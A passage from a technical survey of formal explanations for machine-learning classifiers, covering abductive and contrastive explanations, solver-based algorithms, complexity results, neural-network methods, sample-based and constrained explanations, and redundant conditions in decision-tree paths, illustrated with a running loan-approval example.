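Abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones because a set of features is sufficient for the prediction exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. If a set X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, then changing the features in Y could alter the prediction while every value in X stayed the same, so X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, then some input has the same values on X and a different prediction. The features on which it differs from the original input contain a contrastive explanation, and none of them is in X, so X shares no feature with that explanation.

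Marques-Silva connects this to a problem that researchers on SAT solvers had already studied. The hard constraints, which must hold, describe the model and require a different prediction. The soft constraints, which the solver may drop, each keep one feature at its original value. Together, these constraints are contradictory. A minimal set of soft constraints that still contradicts the hard ones is an abductive explanation. A minimal set whose removal resolves the contradiction is a contrastive explanation. Existing algorithms for finding either kind of set therefore also compute explanations.

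They can also find *all* the explanations of a prediction. Consider the applicant with high income, low debt and a short history:

1. Fix nothing. The solver finds a denial in which only income has changed, so {income} is a contrastive explanation. Every abductive explanation must now contain income.
2. Fix income. The solver finds a denial in which only debt has changed, so {debt} is a contrastive explanation too.
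3. Fix income and debt. The solver proves that κ cannot deny, so the pair is sufficient. It is also minimal, because any smaller set misses one of the two contrastive explanations.

Any other abductive explanation would have to contain both income and debt, and then it wouldn't be minimal. The search is complete.

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, use a similar duality to compute rules for people who received a bad outcome, such as a rejected loan. A counterfactual is an input that gets the good outcome instead. Counterfactuals are easier to search for than rules. Suppose there are 34 features with N possible values each. Testing every change to a given set of 10 features takes N¹⁰ runs of the classifier. Testing whether 10 fixed features guarantee the outcome takes N²⁴, because the other 24 can vary. Geng and colleagues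 therefore use GeCo, an existing program that searches for counterfactuals, and extend a rule whenever GeCo finds an exception:

1. Start with an empty rule.
2. Use GeCo to look for counterfactuals that satisfy the rule. If it finds none, accept the rule.
3. For each counterfactual, list the literals that are true of the applicant but false of the counterfactual. Adding any one of them to the rule excludes that counterfactual.
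4. Find a minimal set of literals that excludes every counterfactual on the list, add it to the rule and return to step 2.

In one example, a bank turns down a 50-year-old customer with four open accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The current rule is "if age is at most 50 and there are at least four accounts, deny". GeCo finds two customers whom this rule covers but the model approves, one with five accounts and an income of 900, and another with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. The condition "at most four accounts" would exclude the first, "debt is at least 10,000" would exclude the second, and "income is at most 500" would exclude both. Adding the income condition gives a rule with three conditions, which the method accepts if GeCo finds no further exceptions.

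These rules contain inequalities, unlike the abductive explanations defined earlier, so they can cover customers whose values differ from the applicant's. Marques-Silva notes that formal explanations have also been extended to inequalities, with algorithms that are efficient in practice.

Geng and colleagues compared their rules with those of Anchors and of MinSetCover, which tests its rules only on recorded instances. They report exceptions to about 87% of the rules from Anchors and, on a census data set, to 97.4% of those from MinSetCover, but none to the rules from the greedy version of their own method. However, they searched for exceptions with GeCo, which the greedy method had already used to accept its rules. GeCo tries only a sample of each feature's values, so it can miss exceptions. The exceptions it finds are real, so Anchors and MinSetCover may have even more faulty rules than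 reported. Using a complete solver in step 2 would prove whether a rule has exceptions, if the solver could handle the model.

### Which models are easy to explain?

The deletion algorithm needs few calls to the solver, but a single call can take very long. Ordyniak and colleagues analysed how the time to find an explanation grows with the size of the model. They distinguish between finding any minimal explanation and finding one with the fewest features:

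| Model | Any minimal abductive explanation | A smallest abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Majority vote of trees, such as a random forest | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Rule set or rule list | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as finding values that make an arbitrary logical formula true, and a *co-NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as proving that no such values exist. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either kind of problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

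Explanations are easy to compute for a single decision tree because a program can check each leaf separately. With 30 features and 1,000 leaves, the deletion algorithm needs at most 30,000 leaf checks. For a forest with a fixed number of trees, the time is still polynomial, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that explaining a forest is co-NP-hard even if no tree exceeds a constant size.

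The result for rule sets is less intuitive, since each rule is easy to read. Take the lender's three approving rules, with "deny" as the default. The classifier denies an applicant only if no rule fires, which means that the applicant fails at least one condition of every rule:

> (low income or high debt) and (low income or short history) and (high debt or short history)

Deciding whether any values satisfy a formula of this form is the standard SAT problem. With three short rules the answer is obvious, but with hundreds of rules that share features, avoiding one rule can force another to fire. The problem remains co-NP-hard even with a fixed limit on the number of conditions per rule. However, Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the steep part of the growth in running time depends only on the number of rules, not the number of features, so the problem is manageable when there are few rules.

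*PyXAI* (2026), a slide deck about the software library of the same name, lists nine reasoning tasks, such as identifying the features that are irrelevant to a class. All nine are NP-hard for decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and certain neural networks. *PyXAI* calls the result for decision lists somewhat surprising, because a decision list looks more like a decision tree than a neural network. Someone who extracts a rule list to make a model understandable may therefore get something harder to explain formally than a tree.

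Contrastive explanations are sometimes easier to compute than abductive ones. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find the smallest contrastive explanation in polynomial time. For any model with yes/no features that classifies inputs quickly, a program can find a small one by changing each feature alone, then each pair, then larger sets. With 30 features, there are only 4,525 ways to change up to three of them. This search doesn't work for abductive explanations, because a single run of the model can refute a rule but can't show that it holds for every input it covers.

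These hardness results describe the worst case. Marques-Silva reports that careful encodings and modern solvers have made it possible to explain fairly complex ensembles. He also names another easy family, naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent given the class. The time between finding one abductive explanation and the next grows only polynomially for these classifiers.

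### Neural networks

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied the deletion algorithm to neural networks in their paper on abduction-based explanations. Marques-Silva dates these first experiments to 2019 and sees "no observable improvements since then" for explanations that hold over the whole feature space. Three papers from 2026 report progress on neural networks, two of them on this kind of explanation. Queiroz and colleagues divide the feature space into slices, and Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use quick estimates to avoid calling the solver. In the third paper, *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues explain much larger networks but allow only small changes to the input.

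| Method | Networks tested | Where the guarantee holds | Is the result minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain slicing | 2 to 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons, 9 to 25 inputs | Whole feature space | Yes |
| Bound propagation | 3 to 8 layers of 3 to 16 neurons, 4 to 784 inputs | Whole feature space | Yes |
| FAME | Small image classifiers and one residual network with 7 main layers | Neighbourhood of the input | Only relative to its estimates, unless an exact solver finishes the job |

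Domain slicing splits the range of a feature in half and checks each half separately. The feature can be dropped from the explanation only if the prediction is fixed in both halves. A narrower range can settle whether a neuron is active, which removes its yes/no variable. In one example, a neuron computes −x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Its sum lies between −0.3 and 0.8, so it may or may not be active. In the upper half of x₂'s range, from 0.35 to 0.5, the sum is never negative, so a linear equation can replace the ReLU constraints.

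Queiroz and colleagues tested this on five data sets. The largest saving came on a heart disease data set, using a network with four hidden layers, where three slices cut the total time for a set of patients by 40%, from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds. Slicing never saved time on networks with two hidden layers. On another data set, three slices raised the total time for a network with four hidden layers from 463 to 626 seconds.

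In the baseline runs without slicing, going from two hidden layers to four multiplied the computation time by between 31 and 344, depending on the data set, so a 40% saving is small by comparison. On the heart disease data, the total time rose from 10 seconds to 3,318.

Bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could output, layer by layer. In the lender's one-neuron network, fixing income and debt at 1 means that income + debt + history − 1 lies between 1 and 2. The score for "approve" is therefore at least 1, above the 0.5 for "deny", so history can be dropped from the explanation without calling the solver. In larger networks, the bounds are often too wide because the calculation ignores that several neurons depend on the same inputs. Gomes and colleagues give an example in which an output's true range is 0.2 to 1.4, but the calculated range extends to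 1.7. When the bounds don't settle whether a feature can be dropped, Gomes and colleagues pass them to the solver, which then has fewer possibilities to consider. The explanations are the same as those from the original method.

On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the average time per explanation fell from 459 to 126 seconds for a network with six layers of eight neurons, but rose from 73 to 122 seconds for a smaller network with four such layers. For the larger network, the solver's total time for 20 images fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so almost all the remaining time went into the new calculations.

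The methods in these two papers are faster than the original, which conflicts with Marques-Silva's assessment. But the papers' networks have fewer than 100 neurons, and the original method could also explain all of them. Neither paper shows that explanations over the whole feature space are now feasible for networks where they previously weren't.

### Explanations that hold near the input

FAME reaches larger networks by proving a weaker statement. A distance-restricted explanation considers only inputs whose features all lie within a distance ε of the original values:

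> for all x in F with |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

If X is minimal for this condition, it is a distance-restricted abductive explanation. Checking whether any input in the neighbourhood changes the prediction is also central to research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that receive a different prediction. Tools that verify a network's robustness to such alterations can therefore also compute these explanations.

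The restriction changes what the explanation means. Suppose the lender codes its yes/no features as 1 and 0 and sets ε to 0.05. No other applicant is that close, so no features need to be fixed to guarantee the decision, and every explanation is empty. For images, the rule "if these pixels have these values, the network predicts a seven" is guaranteed only when every other pixel stays almost as it was.

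FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, removes many pixels from an explanation at once instead of testing them one by one. Pixels that pass separate tests can't always be removed together safely. For example, κ still approves the lender's applicant with three favourable features if any one feature varies, but not if two vary together. For each competing class, FAME therefore adds up the most that each free pixel could contribute to the class's score. It can free a group of pixels if these totals are too small for any competing class to overtake the predicted one.

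In an example from the paper, the first competing class is 10 points behind and the second is 20 points behind. Pixel 1 could add up to 2 points to the first class and 8 to the second, pixel 2 could add 7 and 4, and pixel 3 could add 3 and 3. FAME first frees pixel 3 because it uses at most 30% of either margin, compared with 40% for pixel 1 and 70% for pixel 2. It can then free pixel 1, for totals of 5 and 11. Pixel 2 has to stay fixed because it would bring the first total to 12, which exceeds the 10-point margin. FAME recalculates the contributions after each round, and the estimates become tighter because FAME limits how many of the remaining pixels can vary at the same time.

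On a convolutional network for traffic signs with ε = 0.01, FAME took 7.4 seconds on average and fixed 322 features. VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact solver, took 185 seconds and fixed 338. Unlike FAME, VERIX+ guarantees a minimal explanation, but minimal explanations differ in size, so FAME's explanation can still be smaller. Running VERIX+ on FAME's result to guarantee minimality raised the time to 138 seconds. On a fully connected network for the same signs, FAME fixed more features than VERIX+ (333 compared with 313), although Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations.

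The largest network was a residual network, in which shortcuts carry values past some layers. It had more than 4,000 neurons and classified colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. The exact method ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor, with each colour value allowed to change by at most 2/255. They freed 476 pixels on average, so the explanation fixed more than half of the image. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a final search for more pixels to free. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since the final search should only increase the number of freed pixels.

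With either figure, the explanation covers only images that are nearly identical to the original. It is proven for a network that the other two methods haven't been shown to handle, but it covers much less of the network's behaviour than a rule over the whole feature space would. Proving sufficiency only among the inputs in a sample also avoids the computation needed to encode a large model.

### Bugs in formal explainers

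A proof about a model can be relied on only if the program that produces it is correct. If the encoding given to the solver differs from the model, the solver can prove something that is true of the encoding but false of the model.

PyXAI is a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues write in *PyXAI* that the library uses the model itself to generate explanations, which ensures that they are faithful. Huang, Izza and colleagues examined the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025). Marques-Silva, a co-author, cites the study as evidence that publicly available formal explainers can have bugs. CRIL, the French laboratory behind PyXAI, has published files for three of the study's examples. One concerns a bug in the tie-breaking rule, and the other two concern contrastive explanations for random forests and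 boosted trees.

A formal explanation can be wrong if the explainer's encoding breaks ties differently from the model. Suppose a lender uses a forest of two trees, one that approves a loan if income is high and one that approves it if debt is low, and denies the loan if the trees disagree. If the encoding approves the loan in a tie, the solver will correctly prove that high income is sufficient for approval in the encoding. The explainer will then output "if income is high, approve", although the actual forest denies everyone with high income and high debt.

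Errors of this kind are easier to detect when an explainer reports that a set of values is not sufficient, because it can supply a counterexample and anyone can run the model on it. When it reports that the set is sufficient, users can't confirm this by testing a single input, because the result means that no counterexample exists. Marques-Silva mentions some work on certifying explainers, which would give users a reason to trust reports of sufficiency.

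## When is a rule that fits the data a formal explanation?

A rule learner tests a rule on examples, while a solver tests it on every input the model could receive. Both tests use the same condition, in which v is an instance, X is a set of features and D is a set of inputs:

> for all x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

If D is the whole feature space, this condition is the definition of sufficiency from the first section, and a minimal X is an abductive explanation. If D is a sample, it means that the rule has no exceptions in the sample. D can also be the set of inputs that can occur in practice or, for the distance-restricted explanations in the previous section, the set of inputs close to v.

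Values that are sufficient over the whole feature space are also sufficient in every sample, because each sample is part of that space. They may not be minimal there, because the sample may lack the inputs that made one of the values necessary. Removing values until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency leaves a minimal set for the sample, so every abductive explanation contains a sample-based one. The converse fails, because a rule without exceptions in a sample can have exceptions outside it.

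### The lender's classifier with two applicants missing

Three digits represent each applicant's income, debt and history, with 1 for a favourable value and 0 for an unfavourable one. Suppose the sample contains 111, 110 and 011, whom κ approves, and 001, 010 and 000, whom κ denies. The two missing applicants, 100 and 101, have high income and high debt.

| Applicant | Prediction | Explanations in the sample | Explanations over the whole feature space |
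|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | approve | high income; low debt and long history | any two of high income, low debt and long history |
| 110 | approve | high income | high income and low debt |
| 011 | approve | low debt and long history | low debt and long history |
| 001 | deny | high debt | low income and high debt |
| 010 | deny | low income and short history | low income and short history |
| 000 | deny | high debt; low income and short history | any two of low income, high debt and short history |

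The rule "if income is high, approve" applies to 111 and 110 and is right both times, so it has no exceptions in the sample. Over the whole feature space, its precision is 75%, because κ denies 100. For 011 and 010, the sample gives the same explanation as the whole feature space, but we cannot tell from the sample which explanations are reliable.

Some rule learners search for these sample-based explanations. If the classes are the model's predictions, each minimal subset of feature values that the AQ algorithm finds is a sample-based abductive explanation of the example it started from. An extracted rule also explains every sampled input it covers, though only relative to that sample, if it consists of feature values, has no exceptions in the sample and would have some if any literal were removed.

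### Explanations relative to a sample

Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, define a sample-based abductive explanation for an input v as a minimal set of v's feature values such that every input in the sample with those values gets the same class as v. They point out that this is an ordinary abductive explanation under the artificial constraint that only the inputs in the sample can occur.

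The main advantage is speed, because testing whether some values are sufficient takes only one pass through the sample. The time for a test is proportional to the number of features times the number of inputs. The deletion algorithm from the previous section can find an explanation by making a pass through the sample in place of each call to the solver, which multiplies the time by the number of features. With 10,000 inputs and 30 features, a test compares at most 300,000 values, and finding an explanation takes at most 9 million comparisons. The size and type of the model make no difference once its predictions are known, so the method also works for models that are too large to encode or that outsiders cannot inspect.

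Contrastive explanations are easy to find too. Each sampled input with a different prediction from v gives a list of the features on which it differs from v, and the minimal lists are the contrastive explanations. For 111, the denied applicants 001, 010 and 000 give the lists {income, debt}, {income, history} and {income, debt, history}. The first two are minimal, and their minimal hitting sets are {income} and {debt, history}, the two explanations in the table. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) computes all the contrastive explanations this way in polynomial time and then derives the abductive ones from them.

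The same paper recommends sample-based explanations as a rigorous alternative to Anchors, which only estimates precision. A sample-based explanation makes an exact claim about a stated set of inputs, such as "no exceptions among these 10,000", and anyone with the sample and the predictions can check it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) therefore describes these explanations as rigorous given the sample. The sample can be the original data, inputs generated by an explanation tool, or both. LIME, for example, queries the model on altered copies of an input.

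One argument for relying on a sample is that models are learned from data, not from a complete search of the feature space. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) report this argument in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* and call the approach a "coherent echo" of how machine learning works. But a lender uses the model to decide about new applicants, and those applicants are the people who will ask for explanations.

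The definition also has a gap when it is applied to new applicants. Nobody in the lender's sample has both high income and high debt, so this pair of values passes the test automatically. It counts as sufficient both for approving 101 and for denying 100, although it is not minimal in either case. Amgoud and colleagues avoid this by requiring v to belong to the sample. A lender who follows them has to add each new applicant to the sample before explaining the decision.

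### Explanations that contradict each other

In the lender's sample, "high income" explains the approval of 110 and "high debt" explains the denial of 001. An applicant with high income and high debt fits both explanations, but κ can't both approve and deny the same person.

This cannot happen with explanations over the whole feature space. If two explanations for different classes covered the same input, κ would have to assign it both classes. So if two sample-based explanations conflict, we know that at least one has an exception without running the model on an input that both cover. In the lender example, both have exceptions. κ denies 100, which contradicts "if income is high, approve", and approves 101, which contradicts "if debt is high, deny".

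Amgoud and colleagues list ten properties that an explainer could have and prove which of them can hold together. For explainers that draw on a sample and use only the instance's own values, the following three are incompatible:

- *Success*: every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- *Irreducibility*: dropping any value from an explanation would create an exception in the sample.
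- *Coherence*: explanations of different classes never fit the same input.

The lender's sample is enough to show this. "High income" is the only minimal explanation for 110, and "high debt" is the only one for 001. An explainer can output both, which makes it incoherent, leave one applicant without an explanation, or add a value that the sample doesn't require.

Amgoud and colleagues find the same conflict in a data set of 101 zoo animals, each with 16 features. They assume a classifier that gets all 101 right. "Gives milk" then explains why it classifies the antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" explains why it classifies the crow as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the feature space includes the combination. Cooper and Amgoud give a real counterexample for a similar pair of explanations. If mice are mammals because they give milk and eagles are not mammals because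 they lay eggs, the platypus fits both explanations.

Sample-based explanations can also change when the model does not. Suppose the lender adds instance 100 to the sample. "High income" is then no longer sufficient for the approval of 111, and two new minimal explanations replace it: "high income and low debt" and "high income and long history".

Amgoud and colleagues propose two ways to restore coherence, and both run in polynomial time. The *irrefutable* explainer keeps a set of values only if it is sufficient in the sample and conflicts with no other sufficient set. In the zoo data, one irrefutable explanation for the antelope lists 14 of its 16 features, none of which can be removed. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that a user learns very little from an explanation that long.

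The *surrogate* explainer fits a simpler model to the sample, such as a decision tree that agrees with κ on every sampled input, and then explains the tree's predictions over the whole feature space. Such a tree always exists, and its explanations never conflict because it assigns one class to each input. In the zoo data, the tree tests for milk first, since milk separates all the mammals from the other animals. "Gives milk" is enough to explain the antelope, while every explanation for a bird must include "gives no milk".

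However, an explanation can be coherent and still be wrong about κ. At least two decision trees fit the lender's sample perfectly:

- One tests income first. It approves everyone with high income, and approves the others only if they have low debt and a long history. It explains 110 by "high income" and 001 by "low income and high debt".
- The other tests debt first. It denies everyone with high debt, and approves the others if they have high income or a long history. It explains 110 by "high income and low debt" and 001 by "high debt".

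Each tree gives one explanation that is true of κ and one that is false. On this sample, income and debt score equally on standard measures for choosing the first test, such as entropy, so the choice between the two trees is arbitrary.

### Inputs that cannot occur

A rule required to hold over the whole feature space may have to cover impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The classifier still assigns a class to such an input, and a single one can prevent a solver from dropping a feature from the explanation. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) argue in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this makes formal explanations longer than they need to be. Impossible inputs also affect contrastive explanations, because the changed input that alters the prediction may describe a person who couldn't exist.

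They address this by adding input constraints, statements φ about which combinations of values are possible. D then consists of the inputs that satisfy φ, and the solver receives φ along with the constraints that describe the model. Yu and colleagues prove that every abductive explanation over the whole feature space contains one that is sufficient given φ, so constraints tend to make these explanations shorter. Constraints tend to make contrastive explanations longer, because φ rules out some of the smaller changes. Every contrastive explanation given φ contains one that holds without φ.

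For the lender, let φ be "nobody with high income has high debt". This excludes 100 and 101 and leaves the six applicants in the sample. The solver can now prove that high income is sufficient for approval. So whether "if income is high, approve" is a formal explanation depends on whether φ is true of applicants, even though the rule is about the classifier.

Yu and colleagues illustrate both effects with a small decision list that predicts incomes from census records. The list predicts a high income for anyone who is married, a low income for any other man who is not listed as a husband, and a high income for everyone else. It therefore predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is listed as "not in family", and the abductive explanation consists of his marital status, relationship and sex. Under the constraint that all men who are "not in family" are separated, his relationship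 and sex are enough. Changing his marital status to "married" is a contrastive explanation without the constraint, but with it his status and relationship have to change together.

The constraint in this example is not true of people in general, since a man who is not in a family may also be divorced or never married. The shorter explanation happens to still be correct despite this error, because the decision list only tests whether he is married.

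### How much constraints shorten explanations

To obtain constraints automatically, Yu and colleagues remove the class column from a data set and treat each remaining feature in turn as if it were the class. A solver then lists minimal rules that predict the feature's values without exceptions in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They applied this to 62 versions of 24 data sets and found an average of 1,964 rules of up to five literals per version. They then explained three kinds of model with and without these rules. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for decision lists on four of the data sets:

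| Data set | Abductive, without constraints | Abductive, with constraints | Contrastive, without constraints | Contrastive, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Compas | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

The gains were smaller where explanations were already short. For boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees, the average length of an abductive explanation on the lending data fell only from 1.99 features to 1.80.

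Constraints also change how often other explainers are correct. Yu and colleagues tested whether the features that Anchors selected were sufficient. For neural networks with binary weights, an average of 6.6% of the explanations were sufficient over the whole feature space, but 70.1% were sufficient among the inputs that satisfied the mined rules. For decision lists, the figures were 24.0% and 73.9%. Only D differed between the two tests. Yu and colleagues consider the higher figures more realistic, on the assumption that the mined rules are valid.

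Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with decision trees and random forests on 13 data sets. They mined short association rules, which are if-then statements about the records, with 100% confidence, meaning that each rule held for every record it applied to. They added these rules to a starting set of constraints that are true by definition, for example that anyone over 60 is also over 25. To save time, they looked for values that fix the votes of more than half the trees in a forest. Such values are sufficient for the forest's prediction but not always minimal.

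The table gives the average reduction in the size of explanations for random forests on six of the data sets:

| Data set | Records | Limit of 100 rules | Limit of 100,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| cnae | 1,080 | 16.8% | 96.7% |
| divorce | 170 | 9.5% | 82.6% |
| biodegradation | 1,055 | 0.1% | 37.4% |
| compas | 6,172 | 0% | 7.4% |
| cleveland | 303 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| balance | 576 | 0% | 0% |

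The size of the effect depends on the data set and on how many rules one assumes. For the divorce data, the program could add as many as 100,000 rules from a training set of only 119 records. With so few records, many combinations of conditions are missing by chance, and the mined rules treat these combinations as impossible.

Before measuring the reductions, Audemard and colleagues discarded all test instances that violated a mined rule. This was necessary because an instance that violates the constraints isn't in D. But the reductions were therefore measured only on instances that satisfied every constraint, and the discarded instances are counterexamples to some of the constraints.

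### Explanations that name irrelevant features

A true constraint can still produce a misleading explanation. Yu and colleagues give an example with a classifier identical to the lender's. Suppose that everyone with a short credit history has high income and low debt. The only possible applicant with a short history is then 110, whom κ approves. The rule "If history is short, approve" has no exceptions among the possible inputs, and its only literal can't be removed, so it is a formal explanation of the approval, even though a short history only ever counts against an applicant.

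Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous. They are logically correct, but they hold only because one feature is a sign of another. There can also be a huge number of them. In one of their examples, the classifier uses only one of n yes/no features, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are true. With 21 features, an input with every feature true has 184,757 minimal explanations, and only one of these names the feature that the classifier uses.

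Their remedy is to discard an explanation if another sufficient set of values covers all the same possible inputs and at least one more. In the lender's case, the constraint about short histories leaves five possible applicants: 110, 111, 101, 011 and 001. The approval of 110 has three minimal explanations. "High income" and "low debt" each cover three applicants, including 110, while "short history" covers only 110. The remedy therefore removes "short history".

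This takes more computation, because to confirm that an explanation passes, a program has to consider every rival set of values and show that the rival either has an exception or doesn't have greater coverage. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the one for testing sufficiency. In a sample, the comparison still takes only polynomial time, but an input missing from the sample can change which explanation has the greater coverage.

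### When the constraints are extracted rules

Some input constraints are true by definition, and experts can supply others. A constraint mined from data is also an extracted rule, except that it predicts the value of a feature instead of the class. It can be wrong for the same reason as any other rule learned from examples.

In the lender's sample, both applicants with high income have low debt, so a program that mines the sample will find the rule "if income is high, debt is low". With this rule as a constraint, a solver proves that high income is sufficient for approval. The proof is valid, but if an applicant like 100 appears, the explanation is as wrong as the one taken directly from the sample, because the constraint excludes the same two inputs that were missing from the sample.

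More generally, if a program mines every rule, of any length, that has no exceptions in a sample, only the inputs in the sample satisfy all the rules. Any other input is a combination of values that the sample lacks, so a long enough rule excludes it. Explanations under these constraints are then sample-based explanations. Limiting rule length, as both groups did, excludes fewer inputs and puts D somewhere between the sample and the whole feature space.

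Yu and colleagues tested their mined rules on held-out records, and the average rule was right for about 99% of them. This is high for a single rule, but a proof may use many rules. If 2,000 rules each fail for 1% of people, the average person violates 20 of them. Most explanations are still safe if the violations are concentrated among a few unusual people, but those people need correct explanations too. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee that mined rules hold for the whole feature space, and they suggest removing rules that fail on validation data.

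They also provide a way to find which constraints an explanation depends on. It works like the deletion algorithm but removes constraints instead of features, leaving only those the proof needs. For the lender, the result would be "high income guarantees approval, provided that nobody with high income has high debt". A loan officer can judge from experience whether that condition holds, without knowing anything about the classifier.

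Audemard and colleagues likewise let users filter the mined rules, and one of their examples shows why this filtering matters. A random forest decides whether to grant loans of $100,000, and one approval has the explanation "aged 26 to 60 with an income above $50,000". If a program mines the rule "everyone aged 26 to 60 has an income above $50,000" and the user trusts it, the explanation shrinks to "aged 26 to 60". But the longer explanation was minimal, so the forest must refuse some possible applicants in this age group who earn $50,000 or less, and the shorter explanation would be wrong about all of those it refuses.

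Even a true constraint may not hold for every input the classifier receives, because applicants mistype their incomes and systems merge the wrong records. κ classifies these inputs too, and only an explanation over the whole feature space covers them.

### Changing the model to fit the rule

When a mined rule about the class has no exceptions in the records, Audemard and colleagues instead change the forest so that it follows the rule, an operation they call rectification. In the loan example, the records support the rule "if income is above $50,000 and the job is permanent, grant the loan", but the forest predicts a refusal for an applicant aged 25 or younger who meets both conditions. Rectification finds the paths in each tree that are compatible with the rule's conditions but vote against the loan, and extends them so that they vote for it whenever both conditions hold. The rule then holds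 for the forest on every possible input, so the two conditions are sufficient for the forest to predict that the loan is granted.

On 12 of the 13 data sets, rectified forests predicted the true classes slightly better than the originals, but they were also larger. On the biodegradation data, the average forest grew from about 12,600 nodes to 398,000. The proof applies only to the rectified forest, so the rule still cannot explain a decision that the original forest made.

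## Is a path in a decision tree a good explanation?

A path in a decision tree is a rule that always holds for the tree, because every input that meets all the path's conditions gets the class at its end. An abductive explanation must also be minimal, and a path often is not.

Suppose the lender writes its classifier as a tree that tests debt first, then income, and then credit history if the first two don't settle the answer. The tree has six paths:

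| Path | Prediction | Unnecessary condition |
|---|---|---|
| low debt, high income | approve | none |
| low debt, low income, long history | approve | low income |
| low debt, low income, short history | deny | low debt |
| high debt, high income, long history | approve | high debt |
| high debt, high income, short history | deny | high income |
| high debt, low income | deny | none |

An applicant with high debt, high income and a long history gets a loan because of the income and the history. The path also lists the high debt, so the applicant might conclude that the debt helped. The other three unnecessary conditions mislead in the same way, since each counts against the prediction it appears to support.

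Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call this problem path explanation redundancy. Their remedy is the path explanation, a minimal set of features whose conditions on the path guarantee the prediction. It uses the conditions as they appear in the tree. If a path requires an age of 18 to 25, the explanation for a 20-year-old includes "aged 18 to 25" rather than "aged 20", so it covers more people. A path explanation can only include features that the path tests. For the applicant with three favourable features, the path explanation from the tree above is "low debt and high income". It omits the two other abductive explanations because both include the history, which the path does not test.

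### How much longer than necessary can a path be?

Izza and colleagues prove that a path can have m conditions when one would be enough, where m is the number of features. They use a classifier that predicts "yes" if at least one of m yes/no features is true. For example, a lender might flag an application for review if it shows any of ten warning signs. A tree has to test the signs one at a time, and it flags the application at the first sign that is present. If an application shows only the last sign, its path is "sign 1 absent, sign 2 absent, …, sign 9 absent, sign 10 present", although the last condition is sufficient on its own.

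Changing the order of the tests only changes which sign comes last, so even the smallest possible tree has such a path. With ten signs, nine of the eleven paths contain unnecessary conditions. The longest path that flags an application covers only one in 1,024 points of the feature space, but applications may often follow it in practice. If the signs are rare and equally frequent, most flagged applications show just one sign, and about a tenth of all flagged applications follow the longest path.

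Two tests are enough to make a condition on a path redundant. Suppose a tree chooses between "approve" and "deny" by testing one yes/no feature and, on one of the branches, a second. The other branch ends in a leaf, say "deny". The second test must lead to "approve" on one side and "deny" on the other, or it would not affect the decision. On the path to the second "deny", the first condition is unnecessary, because the tree also denies everyone who takes the other branch at the first test.

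Some trees have no unnecessary conditions. Suppose a lender approves employees if their income is high and self-employed applicants if their savings are high. A tree that tests employment first and then either income or savings has four paths, and every condition on them is needed. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree has no unnecessary conditions only if its paths form a set of non-overlapping rules with no superfluous rule or literal. They consider such trees very unlikely in practice.

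### Redundancy in published and learned trees

Izza and colleagues checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, some from the early days of tree learning. All 24 have at least one path with an unnecessary condition, and such paths make up between 11% and 80% of a tree's paths. Eight of the trees have only two tests, so their redundancy follows from the argument above.

They also trained trees on public data sets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI. The second is designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to six tests per path. The table shows some of its results. The last column averages only over the paths that have something to remove:

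| Data set | Paths in the tree | Paths with unnecessary features | Share of the feature space they cover | Unnecessary features per affected path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 80% | 44% | 24% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Compas | 39 | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |
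| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | 0% | – |

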